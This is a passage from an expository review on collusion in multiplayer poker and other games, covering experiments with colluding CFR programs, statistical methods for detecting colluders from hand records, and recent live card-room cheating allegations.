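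The other players in this example can hurt A without meaning to. Several players with weak draws may call because they like to see the last card. A sound player profits from such habits at a two-player table, but with more players, the callers may protect one another at the sound player's expense. To A, this can look much like cooperation.

### Why self-play gives no practice against coalitions

In CFR's self-play, each simulated player learns only from its own winnings and randomizes its actions independently. Copies of a program may still learn to cooperate when it benefits each of them individually, such as by checking down a hand in a satellite tournament to help eliminate an all-in player. But they never face two opponents who coordinate through a secret random signal, or one who gives up chips so that a partner can win more. A strategy trained this way could be hard for any single player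 to beat and still have serious weaknesses against two players who collude.

Mazrooei and colleagues trained colluding programs by changing the payoffs and then running CFR as usual. Each colluder's payoff was its own winnings plus 90% of its partner's, the best of the proportions they tried. The game was a shortened version of three-player limit hold'em with two betting rounds. The colluders gained an average advantage of 53 mbb/game against an ordinary CFR strategy. The researchers also used CFR to train a defensive strategy for the third seat, which lost as little as possible to the pair.

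They then created a field of 14 programs, seven with a detailed abstraction and seven with a coarse one, and had every possible group of three play a million hands. The table shows the average results of the seven stronger programs.

| Program's behaviour | Result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Colludes when its partner is at the table (two programs) | 36.6 and 36.1 |
| Defends only when a colluding pair is present | 32.4 |
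| Plays ordinary CFR | 32.1 |
| Always defends | 20.1 |
| Always favours the player on its left | 3.5 |
| Always favours the player on its right | −10.7 |

The program that always defended against collusion won 12 mbb/game less than the ordinary one. The program that defended only when its opponents were colluding did barely better than the ordinary one on average, but only 2 of its 78 possible pairs of opponents were colluding. If the whole difference came from games against those two pairs, it was about 14 mbb/game in those games, though a difference this small could also be luck.

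A program in a real game would not be told who was colluding. To adapt, it would have to detect that two particular players were helping each other, work out how, and compute a reply during play. If it detected collusion where there was none, it would lose something like the 12 mbb/game that always assuming collusion lost in this experiment. Opponents could also fake cooperation to draw it into a strategy they knew how to beat. Adapting may reduce the loss to players who share a secret but not remove it, and leaving the table may be the only complete defence.

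The programs in the last two rows of the table favoured a neighbour who did nothing in return, which cost them 29 and 43 mbb/game compared with ordinary play. Unless the situation itself rewards cooperation, a player who favours a stranger is mostly giving money away, so lasting tacit collusion needs some kind of reciprocity.

### Looking for collusion in hand records

Mazrooei and colleagues mainly aimed to detect colluders without deciding in advance what collusion looks like. Their method measures how much each player's actions help or hurt everyone at the table. Like AIVAT, it uses estimates of what each position is worth to each player. After every action, it attributes the changes in those estimates to the player who acted.

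In their example, A's actions cost A 3 and C 5 but gain B 8. B's actions cost B 6 and C 7 but gain A 13. From these figures the method calculates two scores for the pair. The total impact is the pair's combined effect on itself:

−3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12

The marginal impact compares how each player treats the partner with how they treat the third player:

(8 − (−5)) + (13 − (−7)) = 33

The second score is meant to detect a player who treats one opponent differently from the rest. High scores on either measure mark a pair for closer inspection.

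The 14 programs included two pairs that really colluded, one strong and one weak. The table gives the highest scores in one version of the test, in mbb/game, each with a 95% margin of error of about 15. "Accidental" pairs are programs that always favour a neighbour, whichever program that is.

| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 101 | 109 |
| Weak colluders | 39 | 45 |
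| Accidental, both favour the right | 38 | 120 |
| Accidental, one favours each side (strong programs) | 35 | 22 |

All other pairs scored below 10. The method found the weak colluders even though they lost money overall, so a search for suspiciously large winnings would have missed them. But it could not distinguish deliberate cooperation from careless play that helped another player. One pair that cooperated by accident had the highest marginal impact of any pair, including the strong colluders.

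Mazrooei and colleagues estimate that 90,000 hands would be enough to place the strong colluders near the top, and note that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. This comparison is too favourable because the 90,000 hands are for each group of three. Each pair played in 12 such groups, so each pair's score used more than a million hands with both partners at the table. The programs also played fixed strategies, while human colluders can change their methods or collude only in a few large pots. The researchers used artificial data because they knew of no suitable collection of human hands with confirmed colluders.

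In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) instead use mutual information, which measures how much one player's actions reveal about another's. They report that it detects different degrees of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended the method to poker.

In the heads-or-tails game, two players who follow a hidden coin each look perfectly random when observed alone, but either one's choice reveals the other's, so the mutual information is one bit per round. If both always pick heads, the mutual information is zero, because a choice that never varies carries no information. The measure therefore detects the secret agreement but not the tacit one, although an evenly mixing opponent loses the same amount to both. In poker, honest players' actions also depend on one another, since a raise makes others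 fold, so some mutual information is normal.

An online operator can test more directly whether players are sharing cards. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 7,604,541* describes a system that stores every action in a game and uses Bayesian statistics to test whether players acted as if they knew hidden information. This kind of test is meant to detect cheating in Mazrooei and colleagues' sense, and would not catch partners who coordinate without sharing cards.

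Online bridge has the same problem, since partners can exchange card information by telephone or instant messenger. In *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, Yan (2010) considered this very hard or even impossible to prevent, and therefore asked AI researchers to build programs that could detect it from game records as accurately as human masters can.

### Evidence from a large online game

Studies of real players are easier to find outside poker. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined an online video game in which 20 small teams fight until one is left. Some opposing teams had agreed to attack everyone except each other so that they could finish first and second. The game's designers had confirmed fewer than 100 colluders, too few to train a program on examples of guilty and innocent play.

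Greige and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of opponents who differed from other pairs in how close together they started, how close their final ranks were, how often they met in consecutive matches, and whether they had also played as teammates. One of their two datasets covered 173,603 players in 113,060 matches over three days.

If results were random, about one in 1,000 pairs of teams would finish in the top ten and next to each other in exactly three of five matches. Yet 6,771 of the just over 110,000 pairs of opponents in the larger collection regularly finished in the top ten and within two ranks of each other on average. Most of these players were presumably not colluding, since strong players also tend to finish near the top together. The system therefore only ranks pairs for people to examine. Greige and colleagues considered it better to miss some cheaters than to ban an innocent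 player.

Another approach is to offer players trades that only colluders would accept. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) analyse games in which one player may give up 1 so that another receives 2. A selfish player refuses, but a player who shares winnings with the other accepts, because the pair gains 1. By combining many such offers in each round, an organiser could identify every coalition among *n* players in about log₂ *n* + 2 rounds, or 12 rounds for 1,000 players. The proof assumes that players are rational and act on every profitable offer. Colluders who recognised the test could refuse, and a poker room cannot redesign the game each hand.

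### Recent cases in live poker

Live card rooms have faced suspicions of card sharing and soft play, which means going easy on a particular opponent. In August 2026, a caller to a poker video channel said that several cash-game players at Hollywood Park, a Los Angeles-area card room, had been working together. Sofen (2026), in *Are Phone Bans the Answer to Major Poker Cheating Allegations?*, reports that the room responded by banning all electronic devices from its tables. Red Rock Casino in Las Vegas banned phone calls at the table and any use of phones during a hand.

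The caller also described a two-person method that he suspected players of using in certain Las Vegas rooms. One player allegedly hid a camera in a hat to read the cards as the dealer pitched them, and relayed the information to a partner. The bans do not prove these allegations. If they are true, such a team would know its opponents' cards, which is much more than an advance agreement provides. No betting strategy could fully protect a player against that, so removing the devices makes more sense than adjusting one's play.

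Soft play is harder to judge. In November 2026, the cash-game show Hustler Casino Live suspended two players after allegations of soft play on one of its streams. PokerNews' *Hustler Casino Live Clears Britney of Cheating But Hands Out Suspensions* (2026) reports that the organisers cleared one of them of cheating but found a violation of their conflict-of-interest policies. Such a rule lets organisers act on a relationship between two players without proving why one of them checked or folded.

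### Telling tacit collusion from ordinary play

Hand records can show that two players' actions helped each other, but rarely why. In the satellite example, two honest strangers would check the hand down, and so would two secret partners. A player who never bluffs a friend may be protecting them, or may have learned that they always call. In Mazrooei and colleagues' test, programs that favoured a neighbour but had no partner scored as high as real colluders, even with a million hands for each group.

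The same difficulty came up in a 2005 programming contest based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better in a single round by refusing. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* examines two entries that raised the winning program's score by cooperating with it even while it refused to cooperate in return, which they did not do for standard opponents. The two entries were just as generous to the paper's own entry, whose ordinary method of correcting errors happened to trigger their generosity, so their help to the winner may not have been arranged. The paper concludes that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when its trigger is reasonable ordinary play.

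Statistical methods are more useful for finding explicit collusion than tacit collusion. Partners who share cards should eventually make decisions that their own cards cannot explain, and a shared random plan correlates their choices in ways that independent play would not. Tacit collusion involves no secret coordination to detect. An organiser can change the incentives for it, for example by making prizes less equal, but has little basis for punishing a player who chose the most profitable action.

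### Has anyone let people combine against a strong program?

The main matches in this field did not test a coalition at a shared table. Libratus's opponents studied together but never played in the same hand, while Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals at the Pluribus tables not to collude. In the closest experiments, programs played against other programs. Farina and colleagues used small games, and Mazrooei and colleagues used a shortened version of limit hold'em.

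Organisers could test collusion directly by seating several professionals with one program and splitting the professionals' combined winnings equally among them. They could first forbid all communication, to see whether cooperation arises without it, and then let the players plan before each session. Sharing the winnings would give the players a reason to help one another that no ordinary cash game provides.

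Such a test would take more hands than the original experiment. Pluribus's 10,000-hand match against five professionals had a standard error of 25 mbb/game. If a second run of the same length had the same error, the difference between the two runs would have a standard error of about 35 mbb/game. If cooperation lowered the program's win rate by 53 mbb/game, as much as the colluders gained in limit hold'em, the drop would be only 1.5 times that error. For the drop to be twice the standard error, the test would need about 18,000 hands with cooperation and another 18,000 without.
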